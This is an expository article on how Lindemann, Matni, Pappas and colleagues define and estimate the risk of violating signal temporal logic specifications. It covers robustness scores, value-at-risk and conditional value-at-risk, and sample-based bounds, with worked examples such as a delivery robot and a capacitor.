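# Lindemann, Matni and Pappas on the risk of violating signal temporal logic specifications

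## Requirements over time, safety margins and tail risk

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time, such as a robot's position or a car's distance from the centre of its lane. An engineer can use it to specify that a vehicle must always stay at least a metre from the wall and reach its goal within ten seconds, and a computer can check a recorded run against that requirement. Between 2021 and 2023, Lars Lindemann, Nikolai Matni, George J. Pappas and several co-authors used STL to define a measure of risk for systems whose behaviour varies by chance, and showed how to bound that risk from recorded or simulated runs. Their main test cases are vehicles steered by a neural network.

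### Rare failures and narrow passes

Systems with learned components are hard to assess partly because they work most of the time. Lindemann, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications*, observe that occasional failures keep such systems out of uses where safety matters. They point to the fragility of neural networks, whose output can change sharply after a small change in the input, and to the long tails of training data, since natural variation in weather and lighting includes many conditions that are each rare. They expect failures to become less frequent as the technology improves, but still think a rigorous assessment of the remaining risk is necessary. Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, add that engineers often build machine-learning components without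 any formal guarantee.

In their 2023 article, Lindemann and colleagues also appeal to a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, where a test vehicle running Uber's experimental driving system killed a pedestrian in March 2018. They quote the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, on the need for "safety risk management requirements for testing automated vehicles on public roads" (*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019). According to the investigators, the system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her correctly or predicted her path. They identified the probable cause as the inattention of the human operator, who had been looking at a phone, and listed Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing risk among the contributing factors. In the NTSB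 report, "risk management" therefore refers mostly to organisational matters such as procedures, oversight of operators and layers of backup. A computed risk figure could be used in these procedures, but the NTSB does not argue for any particular way of computing one.

A pass rate doesn't measure how close each run came to failing. A controller that passes 990 of 1,000 simulated runs has an estimated success probability of 99%, whether those 990 runs kept well clear of every obstacle or barely missed one. Lindemann and colleagues argue that this difference matters because failures often occur when a controller isn't robust to modelling errors, disturbances, or differences between the conditions of testing and use. Cleaveland and colleagues make the same point by comparing a robot that stays well inside its safe region with one that moves along the edge, which noise is much more likely to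 push out. The argument is sound for disturbances that shift a trajectory slightly, but it is weaker for a failure like the one in Tempe, where a perception error could put the vehicle metres from where it should have been.

Lindemann, Matni and Pappas began this work together at the University of Pennsylvania and presented the first paper at the 2021 Conference on Decision and Control. The version posted later, *STL Robustness Risk over Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes* (Lindemann, Matni and Pappas, 2022), defined the risk for systems that move in discrete time steps and gave a method for estimating one risk measure, the value-at-risk. They then worked with Lejun Jiang to extend the theory to continuous time and to a second tail measure, the conditional value-at-risk. They posted that work as a preprint (Lindemann, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) and published it in *ACM Transactions on Embedded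 Computing Systems* in April 2023. The 2022 paper led by Matthew Cleaveland, with Radoslav Ivanov of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute among the co-authors, studied neural-network controllers for a small racing car and an underwater vehicle, and how much the risk can grow when the real system differs from the tested one.

Pappas and Lindemann have also described their concerns in public talks. In an undated abstract for *Safe Autonomy with Deep Learning in the Feedback Loop*, Pappas wrote that driverless car crashes and adversarial attacks (inputs designed to fool a network) had exposed the "brittleness of deep learning perception". In *Control for A.I. Safety*, Pappas (2025) named large error rates and lack of robustness as sources of danger in AI that controls physical machines, and included temporal logic among the tools for dealing with them. In *Predictive Runtime Verification of Learning-Enabled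 Systems with Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann said the difficulty arises when sophisticated algorithms meet unknown environments.

### A requirement for a delivery robot

Researchers introduced signal temporal logic (STL) for monitoring signals, where a signal is a value, or a list of values, at each moment of time. Its basic parts are predicates, which are conditions on the system's state at one moment, such as "the robot is in region A". STL builds larger conditions from predicates with "not" and "and". The operator "until" adds a time interval. "φ until ψ within I" means that ψ becomes true at some moment in the interval I, counted from now, and that φ holds up to that moment. Two more operators follow from it. "Eventually" (F) means that a condition holds at some moment in the interval, and "always" (G) means that it holds at every moment. STL can express both a patrol duty ("visit regions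 A, B and C every 10 to 60 seconds") and a safety distance.

The running example in the 2021 and 2023 papers is a robot that must make two deliveries in order, first in region A and then in region B, while it keeps out of regions C and D. In the 2021 version the setting is a hospital, and C and D are places where people may be at work. If each letter stands for "the robot is in this region", the specification φ is

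φ = G[0,3] (¬C ∧ ¬D) ∧ F[1,2] (A ∧ F[0,1] B)

The formula requires the robot to stay out of C and D from time 0 to time 3, to be in A at some moment between times 1 and 2, and to be in B within 1 time unit after that moment. The time limit for reaching B is counted from when the robot is in A, not from time 0, so a robot that is in A at time 1.4 has until 2.4 to reach B. The latest a delivery can end is time 3, when the requirement to avoid C and D also ends.

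On the map, A and C are squares with side length 1, centred at (4, 5) and (2, 3). B and D are discs of radius 0.7, centred at (7, 2) and (6, 4). Lindemann and colleagues draw six fixed paths across the map. Path 1 cuts through D and violates φ. Paths 2 to 6 satisfy φ, but path 2 only just misses D.

### How far a run is from failing

A yes-or-no check puts path 2 in the same class as paths 3 to 6. Fainekos and Pappas (2009) developed the tool for telling them apart before the work on risk. Their paper, *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, uses metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL. It starts with two signals that both meet the requirement "if the value drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within 2 time units". One swings well past both thresholds, while the other barely meets the requirement and a little bounded noise is enough to make it fail.

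Their measure, the robustness degree, is the distance from a trajectory to the nearest trajectory that violates the specification. To compare a trajectory x with another, x′, one takes the gap between them at the moment when they are furthest apart. The robustness degree is then the smallest such gap over all violating trajectories:

RD(x) = inf { sup over t of d(x(t), x′(t)) : x′ violates φ }

Here d is an ordinary distance between states, and "inf" and "sup" are the smallest and largest values, or the limits where no smallest or largest value exists. If a tube around the trajectory has a radius no greater than RD(x), every trajectory inside it satisfies the specification. The measure covers changes in the trajectory's values, with the time limits held fixed, so a delay counts only through the distance it creates between the original and delayed trajectories at each moment.

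Computing RD(x) directly requires a description of all violating trajectories, which is rarely available. Fainekos and Pappas therefore defined a second number, the robust semantics ρ, which a program can compute from the formula piece by piece.

| Part of the specification | Score ρ |
|---|---|
| A predicate, such as "in region A" | Distance to the region's boundary: positive inside, negative outside |
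| not φ | −ρ of φ |
| φ and ψ | The smaller of the two scores |
| φ or ψ | The larger of the two scores |
| always φ within I | The smallest score of φ in the interval |
| eventually φ within I | The largest score of φ in the interval |

The minimum for "and" reflects that a conjunction is only as secure as its weakest part. "Eventually" needs just one good moment, so the best moment in the interval sets the score. For the robot the rules combine into

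ρ = min { min over t in [0,3] of min(−ρC(t), −ρD(t)), max over t in [1,2] of min(ρA(t), max over s in [t, t+1] of ρB(s)) }

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a path never comes closer than 0.40 to C or 0.25 to D, and that its best delivery goes 0.30 deep into A and then 0.50 deep into B. The delivery part scores min(0.30, 0.50) = 0.30 and the avoidance part scores min(0.40, 0.25) = 0.25, so the whole path scores the smaller of the two, 0.25. If the same path cut 0.15 deep into D, the total would be −0.15, however high the delivery score.

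For the six paths in the article, ρ is −0.15 for path 1, 0.01 for path 2 and 0.25 for each of the other four. A path satisfies φ if ρ is positive and violates it if ρ is negative; if ρ is exactly zero, the path may do either. Any trajectory that stays less than 0.01 away from path 2 also satisfies φ. Four different paths can have the same ρ of 0.25 because ρ is a minimum, so it depends only on where a path's margin is smallest.

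For a trajectory that satisfies its specification, ρ is at most the robustness degree and can be much smaller. Fainekos and Pappas give the example of a signal that stays at 0 under the requirement that it always lie between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. The signal violates this only if it leaves the range from −2 to 2, so its robustness degree is 2. But 0 is only 1 away from the nearer end of each range, so ρ is 1. In another of their examples, the two ranges are the numbers from 0 upwards and the numbers from 0 downwards. No signal can violate that requirement, so the robustness degree is infinite, but ρ is 0. The two numbers agree for satisfied specifications that use only "and" and "always", with any "not" applied directly to a predicate, as in pure collision avoidance. The robot's specification contains "eventually", so its scores may be too cautious.

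The definition of the robustness degree for trajectories that violate the specification changed between papers. Fainekos and Pappas gave these trajectories a negative degree, whose size is the distance to the nearest satisfying trajectory. The 2023 article sets their degree to zero, so ρ ≤ RD holds for all trajectories. Under the signed definition, this inequality can fail. For example, a violating trajectory might have a degree of −2 and a ρ of −1, and ρ would then make the violation look milder than it is. The drawback of the 2023 definition is that the robustness degree no longer distinguishes a slight violation from a gross one, although ρ still does to some extent.

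### Chance, cost and the tail

The six paths are fixed, but a car with noisy sensors, the opening example of the 2021 paper, will drive a slightly different course each time it attempts the same street. A stochastic process X models this variation as a function of time and a random outcome ω. Fixing ω gives a single trajectory, called a realization of the process. Each realization has its own score, so the score is a random number with a distribution. The task is to summarise that distribution in a way that gives enough weight to bad runs.

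A risk measure does this for a cost, a random number Z of which less is better. In this setting the cost is the safety margin with its sign reversed, so a wide margin means a low, negative cost. The average of Z is one possible risk measure, but a few dangerous runs can vanish in it among many comfortable ones. Lindemann and colleagues concentrate on two measures of the upper tail, both long familiar in finance. The value-at-risk (VaR) at a level β between 0 and 1 is the smallest number that the cost stays at or below with probability at least β:

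VaRβ(Z) = inf { α : P(Z ≤ α) ≥ β }

The conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) also takes account of how large the costs beyond that point are:

CVaRβ(Z) = inf over α of ( α + E[max(Z − α, 0)] / (1 − β) )

The expectation E[max(Z − α, 0)] is the average amount by which the cost exceeds a threshold α, with runs below the threshold counting as zero. Dividing by 1 − β averages that excess over the tail alone, and the VaR is always a threshold that minimizes the expression. When Z has a continuous distribution, CVaR is the average cost of the runs whose cost is at least the VaR.

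A small invented example shows how far these summaries can diverge. Controllers P and Q each have ten equally likely runs, and the cost is minus the margin in centimetres:

- P: −25, −24, −23, −22, −21, −19, −18, −17, −16, −15
- Q: −28, −27, −26, −25, −24, −23, −22, −22, −2, −1

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that violate the specification | 0 | 0 |
| Mean cost | −20 | −20 |
| VaR at β = 0.8 | −17 | −22 |
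| VaR at β = 0.9 | −16 | −2 |
| CVaR at β = 0.8 | −15.5 | −1.5 |

The controllers have the same pass rate and the same mean. At β = 0.8, Q even has the better VaR, because VaR depends only on the eighth-lowest cost and would stay at −22 if Q's two worst runs ended in a crash. The CVaR at the same level is the average cost of those two runs. For Q, the threshold is −22 and the average excess over it across all ten runs is (20 + 21)/10 = 4.1, so the CVaR is −22 + 4.1/0.2 = −1.5. The worst fifth of Q's runs pass with an average of 1.5 centimetres to spare, against 15.5 for P.

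Moving the VaR to β = 0.9 also reveals Q's weakness, so anyone using VaR needs some idea of how rare the dangerous runs are when choosing the level. The CVaR changes more gradually. Cleaveland and colleagues describe risk measures as a "tuning knob" between the average case and the worst case, and for Q the CVaR rises from the mean of −20, when β is close to 0, to the value of the worst run, −1, at β = 0.9.

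## How the risk of a whole specification is defined

Lindemann and colleagues build the risk of a system under a specification φ on the robustness degree of single runs. Because it varies by chance from run to run, the robustness degree of the process X is a random number, RD(X), and they apply a risk measure R to its negative:

STL robustness risk = R(−RD(X))

The calculation first gives each run a single score, using all the regions, time limits and logical operators in φ. It applies R only after every run has a score.

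### Does the score have a distribution?

A risk measure takes a random variable as its input, and not every quantity that depends on chance is one. The probability that RD(X) exceeds 0.5 is defined only if the outcomes ω for which it does so form an event, a set to which the probability model assigns a probability. A function is called measurable if this holds for every threshold. Without measurability, the VaR and CVaR of the robustness degree are undefined, so Lindemann and colleagues prove that the robustness degree is measurable before they define the risk.

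In discrete time, Lindemann, Matni and Pappas need no further assumptions to prove that the robust semantics and the robustness degree are measurable. For the robust semantics, the proof follows the structure of the formula. A predicate's score at one time step is a continuous function of the state, and changing its sign or taking the smaller of two scores keeps it measurable. "Until", "always" and "eventually" take smallest and largest values over time steps. There are only countably many steps, so the result is measurable even for requirements that never end. The robustness degree is the distance from a trajectory to a fixed set of trajectories, so it changes continuously with the trajectory and is therefore measurable.

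Continuous time has uncountably many moments, so the step-by-step argument fails. As a contrived example, suppose ω is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and A is a set of numbers in that range so irregular that it cannot be assigned a length (standard mathematics implies that such sets exist). The signal is always 0, except that it equals 1 at t = ω if ω is in A. At any fixed moment the signal is 0 with probability 1. But the requirement "the signal equals 1 at some moment between 0 and 1" holds exactly when ω is in A, so its probability is undefined.

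Lindemann and colleagues therefore restrict the continuous-time theory. Formulas must be bounded, which excludes "always" without an end time. They also change "φ until ψ" slightly, so that φ must hold both at the present moment and at the moment when ψ becomes true. The original version requires neither. The change matters only for signals that switch infinitely often in a finite time, which engineers rarely meet. The random choice of a whole trajectory must also be measurable. For the robust semantics, each trajectory must in addition be continuous from the right and have a limit from the left at every moment, which still allows jumps. This part of the proof relies mainly on an earlier result by Ezio Bartocci and colleagues.

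For the pass-or-fail verdict, the 2023 theorem assumes only the bounded formula and the new "until". These assumptions are not enough, because the contrived signal meets both and its probability of passing is still undefined. The proof replaces the minimum over an interval with the value at one moment, but that moment can differ from run to run. This gap doesn't affect the risk, which uses the robustness scores. Right-continuity excludes the contrived signal.

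### A discharging capacitor

Lindemann and colleagues illustrate the definition with a capacitor that discharges through a resistor. The voltage starts at 5 and falls as V(t) = 5 exp(−t/r), where r is the resistance and the capacitance is 1. The resistance is uncertain. It equals 0.5 plus a random number between 0 and 1 that follows a beta distribution with parameters 1.5 and 5, which makes values of r above 1 uncommon. The specification requires the voltage to be at most 1 from 2 seconds onwards:

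φ = G[2,∞) (V ≤ 1)

The voltage only falls, so the tightest moment is t = 2, and a run that passes has a robustness degree of 1 − V(2). (This formula has no end time, so the continuous-time theorem doesn't cover it. The score depends on a single moment, however, and is measurable anyway.)

Lindemann and colleagues report a VaR of about −0.38 at β = 0.9 from 100,000 simulated runs. This means that in at least 90% of runs, the voltage curve could shift by up to 0.38 at every moment and still meet the requirement. A direct calculation gives nearly the same figure. In 90% of cases r is at most 0.95, and 5 exp(−2/0.95) is about 0.61, which leaves a margin of 0.39. Lindemann and colleagues suggest using such a margin to judge how much further uncertainty the system can tolerate, for instance about the starting voltage. With r = 0.95, the voltage could start at 8.2 instead of 5 and still fall to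 1 after two seconds.

### A computable upper bound

For most specifications nobody can compute the robustness degree as easily as for the capacitor. Lindemann and colleagues therefore define the approximate STL robustness risk, R(−ρ(X)), with the robust semantics ρ in place of the robustness degree. It is never lower than the exact risk if R is monotone, which means that a cost that is at most as large as another in every outcome also has at most the same risk. The proof takes two lines:

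1. For every outcome ω, ρ ≤ RD, and so −RD ≤ −ρ.
2. R is monotone, and so R(−RD(X)) ≤ R(−ρ(X)).

The mean, the VaR and the CVaR are all monotone. In their 2021 paper, Lindemann and colleagues point out that the mean plus a multiple of the variance, another common choice, is not. Suppose one system always has a cost of 0 and another has a cost of 0 or −10 with equal probability. The second system is never worse, but its mean plus variance is −5 + 25 = 20, compared with 0 for the first. With a measure like this, the approximate risk could fall below the exact one. The bound still holds if an increasing function converts lost margin into money, because the two costs keep the same order in every run and the same proof applies.

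Because of the bound, an engineer who relies on the approximate risk may reject a good system but won't underestimate the risk. The approximate risk is less reliable for comparing two systems. In the example from Fainekos and Pappas with the ranges from −1 to 2 and from −2 to 1, the signal that stays at 0 has a robustness degree of 2 but a ρ of 1. For a signal that stays at 0.5, both are 1.5. The exact risks are therefore −2 and −1.5, which makes the first signal less risky, but the approximate risks are −1 and −1.5, which reverses the order. Lindemann and colleagues treat the system with the lower approximate risk as less risky. That is safe for specifications where the two scores agree, such as pure collision avoidance, but not in general.

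### Violations

The exact risk does not depend on how severe the violations are, because the robustness degree is 0 for all of them. The negated robustness degree therefore never rises above 0, and neither does its mean, VaR or CVaR. If more than 10% of a car's runs violate the specification, the exact VaR at β = 0.9 is 0, whether the car left its lane by a centimetre or hit a wall.

The robust semantics can be negative, so the approximate risk can be positive. A positive VaR at β = 0.9 means that more than 10% of runs violate the specification. For the capacitor, a violation requires a resistance above 1.24, which happens in about 0.3% of runs. At β = 0.999 the exact VaR is therefore 0, but the approximate VaR is about 0.06, because the voltage after two seconds is about 1.06 at that level.

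A signed robustness degree, like the one Fainekos and Pappas used, would make the exact risk also reflect the size of a violation. Lindemann and colleagues considered and rejected this because, for a run that violates φ, the size of the signed degree measures how robustly the run satisfies "not φ", and they wanted to measure how robustly a run satisfies φ. Their choice is reasonable if the aim is to know how much disturbance a system can absorb before it fails, since a run that has already failed can absorb none. The unsigned degree also preserves the upper bound, whose proof needs ρ ≤ RD in every run. The approximate risk reflects the size of a violation only roughly, because ρ can be much smaller in size than the distance to the nearest trajectory that satisfies the specification.

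### Pass probability and average robustness

A simpler summary is the probability that X satisfies φ, but it leaves out the margin, and applying a risk measure to the pass-or-fail verdict doesn't recover it. Lindemann and colleagues code a pass as 1 and a violation as −1, and remark that the risk of such a two-valued quantity reveals little. Its VaR shows only whether the pass probability reaches β. A negative VaR of the robustness score shows that the pass probability reaches β and also gives a margin. The capacitor's VaR of −0.38 implies that at least 90% of runs pass with a margin of at least 0.38.

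Bartocci and colleagues studied how robustness is distributed over random runs in papers from 2013 and 2015. According to Lindemann and colleagues, that work summarised the distribution by its average. In Lindemann and colleagues' terms, this is the approximate risk with the mean as R and the sign reversed. The invented controllers P and Q have the same average robustness, so this measure doesn't distinguish them. Lindemann and colleagues allow any monotone risk measure. They also start from the robustness degree rather than ρ, which gives the risk a geometric meaning as the size of the disturbance that a run can tolerate.

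### Risk limits on single conditions

In an earlier paper, *Control Barrier Functions for Nonholonomic Systems under Risk Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020), Lindemann, Pappas and Dimarogonas applied the risk measure to each elementary condition rather than to the whole specification. Suppose h(x, X) measures how well a robot at position x meets a condition when X, such as the location of an obstacle, is uncertain. The condition counts as true at time t if R(−h(x(t), X)) ≤ γ, where R is the risk measure and γ is the limit, and the usual operators combine these truth values. An engineer can thus require that the risk of hitting the obstacle be at most γ at each moment. They acknowledge that this logic can't express the requirement that the risk of hitting it at some point during the whole run be at most γ.

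Safaoui, Lindemann and colleagues (2020), in *Control Design for Risk-Based Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, assign a risk to the whole formula but build it from the same elementary risks. The risk of violating "A and B" is the larger of the two separate risks, the risk of violating "A or B" is the smaller, and the risk of violating "always A" is the largest risk of violating A at any moment in the interval. A limit δ on the formula's risk therefore becomes a limit δ on the risks of single conditions at single moments.

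The result can differ greatly from the risk of a whole run. Suppose a run has 100 steps and each fails independently with a probability of 1%. The probability that all the steps succeed is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the probability of at least one failure is about 63%. Every step still meets the limit VaR ≤ 0 at β = 0.99. Lindemann, Pappas and Dimarogonas (2021) note in *Reactive and Risk-Aware Control for Signal Temporal Logic* that a VaR limit is the same as a limit on a probability, and this one requires only that each step succeed with a probability of at least 99%. If each failure gives a negative ρ, the approximate VaR of the whole run is positive at every β above 0.37.

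The 63% figure assumes that failures at different steps are independent. The chance of a failure during the whole run could be as low as 1%, if one misplaced obstacle causes all the failures together, or as high as 100%, if no two failures ever occur in the same run. Limits on single steps don't distinguish these cases, whereas a score for the whole run accounts for the dependence. A designer could guarantee at most 1% overall by requiring a failure probability of 0.01% at each step, but this is far too strict if the failures coincide.

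In any run, the cost of "always" is the highest cost at any single moment, so by monotonicity its risk is at least as high as the risk at any one moment. Limits on single conditions therefore understate the risk of "and" and "always". They overstate the risk of "or" and "eventually". For example, if two independent options each fail with a probability of 10%, the probability that both fail is 1%, but taking the smaller risk gives 10%.

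The per-condition approach helps with controller design. Applying R to a condition removes its randomness and leaves only a restriction on where the robot may go. In an example from Lindemann and colleagues, the robot must stay to the left of a point whose position follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Requiring this with a probability of 0.9 means staying at least 1.3 to the left of the expected position. Once every condition has such a safety margin, a designer can use existing control methods for ordinary STL. The 2021 paper by Lindemann and colleagues extends the idea to events outside the robot's control, such as a sensor failure or a person's request for help.

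Safaoui and colleagues tried the approach on two simulated vehicles that had to avoid a square obstacle and stay close together while one of them reached a goal. They allowed each obstacle condition a violation probability of at most 10%, and each goal condition at most 50%, under the worst disturbance with a given mean and variance. With a controller that ignored the disturbances, 84 of 100 runs failed to reach the goal and some hit the obstacle. With the safety margins, 98 of 100 reached the goal. These counts of whole runs come from simulation, because the limits on single conditions don't imply them.

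## Estimating the risk from sampled runs

The distribution of scores for a car steered by a neural network is usually unknown, but a simulator can produce sample runs. Lindemann and colleagues therefore estimate the approximate risk from runs, without a model of the dynamics, the network or the noise. The runs must be independent and come from the same process. The guarantee applies only to that process, so a bound computed from simulated runs holds only for the simulated car.

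### Reading a bound off the sorted costs

For the VaR, the method has five steps:

1. Collect N independent runs.
2. Compute the score ρ of each run and reverse its sign, which gives N costs.
3. Sort the costs from lowest to highest.
4. Choose a level β and an error probability δ, and compute the margin m = sqrt(ln(2/δ)/(2N)).
5. Read off the cost at position N(β + m), rounded up. If this position is greater than N, the bound is infinite.

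The VaR is at most this cost with probability at least 1 − δ. The cost at position N(β − m), rounded up, gives a matching lower bound.

The margin comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. Let F(α) be the true probability that a run costs at most α, and F̂(α) the share of sampled runs that do. The inequality limits the largest gap between the two:

P( sup over α of |F̂(α) − F(α)| > m ) ≤ 2 exp(−2Nm²)

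Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for m gives the margin in step 4. With probability at least 1 − δ, the sample is one for which this holds: if a share of at least β + m of the sampled runs have a cost of at most α, then so does a share of at least β of all possible runs. The inequality covers every α at once, so bounds at several levels β from the same runs all hold simultaneously with that probability.

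Lindemann and colleagues assume that the costs have a continuous distribution. STL costs often don't, because the same part of the formula can fix the minimum at the same value in many runs. But the inequality also holds for distributions with jumps, so the bound remains valid.

### The delivery robot with uncertain obstacles

In the earlier example, the robot knew where the forbidden regions C and D were. Lindemann and colleagues now let the centres of both regions follow normal distributions around their old positions, so each of the six fixed paths has a random score. They drew 15,000 runs per path and set δ = 0.01, which gives a margin of 0.0133. At β = 0.9, the upper bound is the 13,700th lowest cost and the lower bound is the 13,301st.

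| Path | VaR at β = 0.9, sampled bounds | Exact value, discretized model | VaR at β = 0.975, sampled bounds | Exact value, discretized model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.407 to 0.434 | 0.403 | 0.505 to 0.577 | 0.509 |
| 2 | 0.232 to 0.261 | 0.225 | 0.332 to 0.424 | 0.348 |
| 3 | −0.100 to −0.075 | −0.102 | −0.003 to 0.086 | 0.003 |
| 4 | −0.250 | −0.249 | −0.182 to −0.086 | −0.162 |
| 5 | −0.249 | −0.250 | −0.185 to −0.084 | −0.157 |
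| 6 | −0.249 | −0.249 | −0.249 | −0.249 |

Path 2, which only just missed D when the obstacles were fixed, now violates the specification in more than 10% of runs, since even its lower bound at β = 0.9 is positive. Paths 4, 5 and 6 are similar at this level because the delivery part of the formula limits their margin to about 0.25, and the obstacles rarely reduce it further. At β = 0.975, the bounds guarantee paths 4 and 5 a margin of only about 0.08, while path 6 keeps its full margin. The ranges for paths 4 and 5 no longer overlap with the range for path 6, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance in the sampling. The bounds for each path have a 1% chance of being wrong, so the bounds for all six are correct with probability at least 94%.

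In this example, Lindemann and colleagues give each coordinate of the obstacle centres a variance of 0.2, which is a standard deviation of about 0.45, but their results fit a standard deviation of 0.2. Path 2 clears D by 0.01, so its VaR at β = 0.9 should be roughly 1.28 standard deviations minus 0.01. A standard deviation of 0.45 gives 0.56, while 0.2 gives 0.25, which lies between the sampled bounds of 0.232 and 0.261.

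### Exact values and why they are rarely available

The exact values in the table come from the known distribution of the obstacles. If time is discrete, the formula is bounded, and the state can take only finitely many values, then there are finitely many trajectories to consider. A program can compute the cost of each one and add up the probabilities of those with the same cost. This gives the full distribution of costs, which is enough to calculate any risk measure.

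For the robot, Lindemann and colleagues allowed 33 values for each of the four coordinates of the two obstacle centres, which gives about 1.2 million combinations. This is manageable because the obstacles don't move during a run. If the state can change at every step, the number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with the number of steps. A system with 100 states has 100²⁰, or 10⁴⁰, possible trajectories over 20 steps. The method also requires the probability of every trajectory, which is rarely known for a vehicle that a neural network steers from camera images.

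For paths 1 to 3 at β = 0.9, the exact values are below the sampled lower bounds by at most 0.007. This is probably because the discretization rounds each coordinate towards its mean, by up to about 0.035 within the grid, so the obstacles stray a little less from their mean positions than in the sampled model.

### Averages need a limit on the cost

The CVaR is harder to bound than the VaR, because it depends on how high the worst costs are. Lindemann and colleagues use a result by Wang and Gao from 2010. They first compute the CVaR of the sample, which is roughly the average of its N(1 − β) highest costs, and then add the margin

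sqrt( 5 ln(3/δ) / (N(1 − β)) ) · (b − a)

where a and b are the lowest and highest possible scores. For the lower bound they subtract the same expression with 11 in place of 5.

The range b − a is needed because a finite sample can't rule out a very rare run with a huge loss. Suppose one run in a million has a loss of a billion and the rest have a loss of zero. The CVaR at β = 0.975 is then 40,000, but a sample of 15,000 runs misses the run with the huge loss 98.5% of the time. Lindemann and colleagues therefore clip the scores, counting any score below a as a and any score above b as b. The VaR doesn't require this range, because it depends only on the order of the losses.

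Clipping at b is conservative because it can only raise a run's cost. Clipping at a makes severe violations look milder, so the result may no longer bound the approximate risk. Lindemann and colleagues consider this acceptable because such runs violate the specification anyway. The result still bounds the exact STL robustness risk, in which every violation has a cost of 0, because a clipped violation has a cost of at least 0. This would hold even if a were 0. In the robot example, setting a to 0 would shrink the range from 0.75 to 0.25 and cut the margin to a third, but the result would no longer distinguish slight violations from severe ones.

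Lindemann and colleagues clipped the robot's scores to between −0.5 and 0.25. With this clipping, the margin at β = 0.975 is 0.21, even with 15,000 runs. The CVaR lies between −0.384 and 0.130 for path 4 and between −0.556 and −0.042 for path 6. These ranges overlap, so they don't prove that path 6 is better. For path 1 the upper bound is 0.707, although no clipped cost can exceed 0.5.

The mean is easier to estimate. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of sqrt(ln(2/δ)/(2N)) · (b − a), which is 0.01 for the robot. But the mean costs of paths 4, 5 and 6 are so close together that their ranges overlap.

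### How many runs a bound needs

The VaR bound is finite only if β + m is at most 1. Solving for N gives

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2(1 − β)²)

For β = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, this requires 1,060 runs. With exactly 1,060 runs, the bound is the highest cost in the sample.

Akella, Dixit and colleagues (2022) show in *Sample-Based Bounds for Coherent Risk Measures* that the highest sampled cost is a valid upper bound on the VaR with far fewer runs. It falls below the VaR only if the costs of all N runs do, which has a probability of at most β^N. At β = 0.95, 90 runs bring this probability below 1%.

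| β | Runs for a finite bound by the formula of Lindemann and colleagues | Runs for the highest cost to be a valid bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 265 | 44 |
| 0.95 | 1,060 | 90 |
| 0.99 | 26,492 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 2,649,159 | 4,603 |

All figures are for δ = 0.01. The first formula needs more runs because it covers all levels β at once. Someone interested in a single level needs fewer runs if they directly calculate how likely the cost at a given rank is to fall below the VaR. With 1,000 runs and β = 0.95, about the 967th lowest cost is a valid upper bound on the VaR.

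This difference affects the car simulations by Lindemann and colleagues, who used 1,000 runs per controller. At β = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, their formula gives an infinite bound, but their preprint reports finite ones. For one controller and specification, 998 of the 1,000 runs passed and the reported bound is positive, so it must be at least as high as the second-highest cost. A bound that high is valid by the direct calculation, though their formula doesn't justify it.

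Cleaveland and colleagues use a wider VaR margin, sqrt(ln(π²N²/(3δ))/(2N)), which needs about 4,500 runs for the same β and δ. The extra N² makes the bound hold for all sample sizes at once, so a tester can keep adding runs and stop when the result looks good. With the narrower margin, the tester has to fix N in advance.

The CVaR can need many more runs. Suppose the scores span 3.5 metres, β is 0.85 and the margin should be 0.1 metres. Then

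N = 5 ln(300) · 3.5² / (0.15 · 0.1²) ≈ 233,000

The same margin for the mean takes about 3,250 runs.

### Tighter bounds for the CVaR

Cleaveland and colleagues bound the CVaR with a different result, which Thomas and Learned-Miller proved in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk* (2019). It requires an upper limit c on the cost but no lower limit. Let m′ = sqrt(ln(1/δ)/(2N)), with δ at most 0.5. The bound is the CVaR of an altered sample, in which a share m′ of the probability moves from the lowest costs to c. With the costs sorted as O₁ to O_N, and O_{N+1} = c, the formula is

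CVaRβ ≤ c − (1/(1 − β)) · Σ (O_{i+1} − O_i) · max(i/N − m′ − β, 0)

where the sum runs from i = 1 to N.

Cleaveland and colleagues print this formula with 1/β in place of 1/(1 − β), and 1 − β in place of the last β. Thomas and Learned-Miller use α for the share of runs in the tail, as shown in Thomas's 2020 corrections, *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata*. Cleaveland and colleagues define β as one minus that share, but appear to have copied the formula without converting it. A program using the printed version at β = 0.95 would bound the average of the worst 95% of runs, which is close to the ordinary mean and can be far too optimistic. The meaning of β varies even between papers by the same people. *Risk-Aware Robotics*, a 2024 survey by Akella, Dixit and colleagues, including Lindemann and Pappas, uses β for the share in the tail.

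The Thomas and Learned-Miller bound exceeds the sample's CVaR by at most m′(c − v)/(1 − β), where v is the sample's VaR. In the example with scores spanning 3.5 metres, suppose that v lies 1.5 metres below the highest possible cost, c. Guaranteeing a margin of 0.1 metres then takes about 23,000 runs, a tenth as many as the Wang and Gao bound requires.

The Thomas and Learned-Miller bound can lose its advantage when β is close to 1, because its margin grows with 1/(1 − β), while the Wang and Gao margin grows only with the square root of 1/(1 − β). Almost all runs of the robot's path 6 have a cost of −0.249. At β = 0.9, the Thomas and Learned-Miller bound for this path is about −0.16, slightly better than the −0.146 that Lindemann and colleagues report. At β = 0.975, it is about 0.12, much worse than their −0.042.

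For small samples the approach of Akella and colleagues can be better than either. They also assume a known upper limit c on the cost. If M is the highest cost in the sample, their CVaR bound simplifies to

M + (ε/(1 − β)) · (c − M), with ε = 1 − δ^(1/N)

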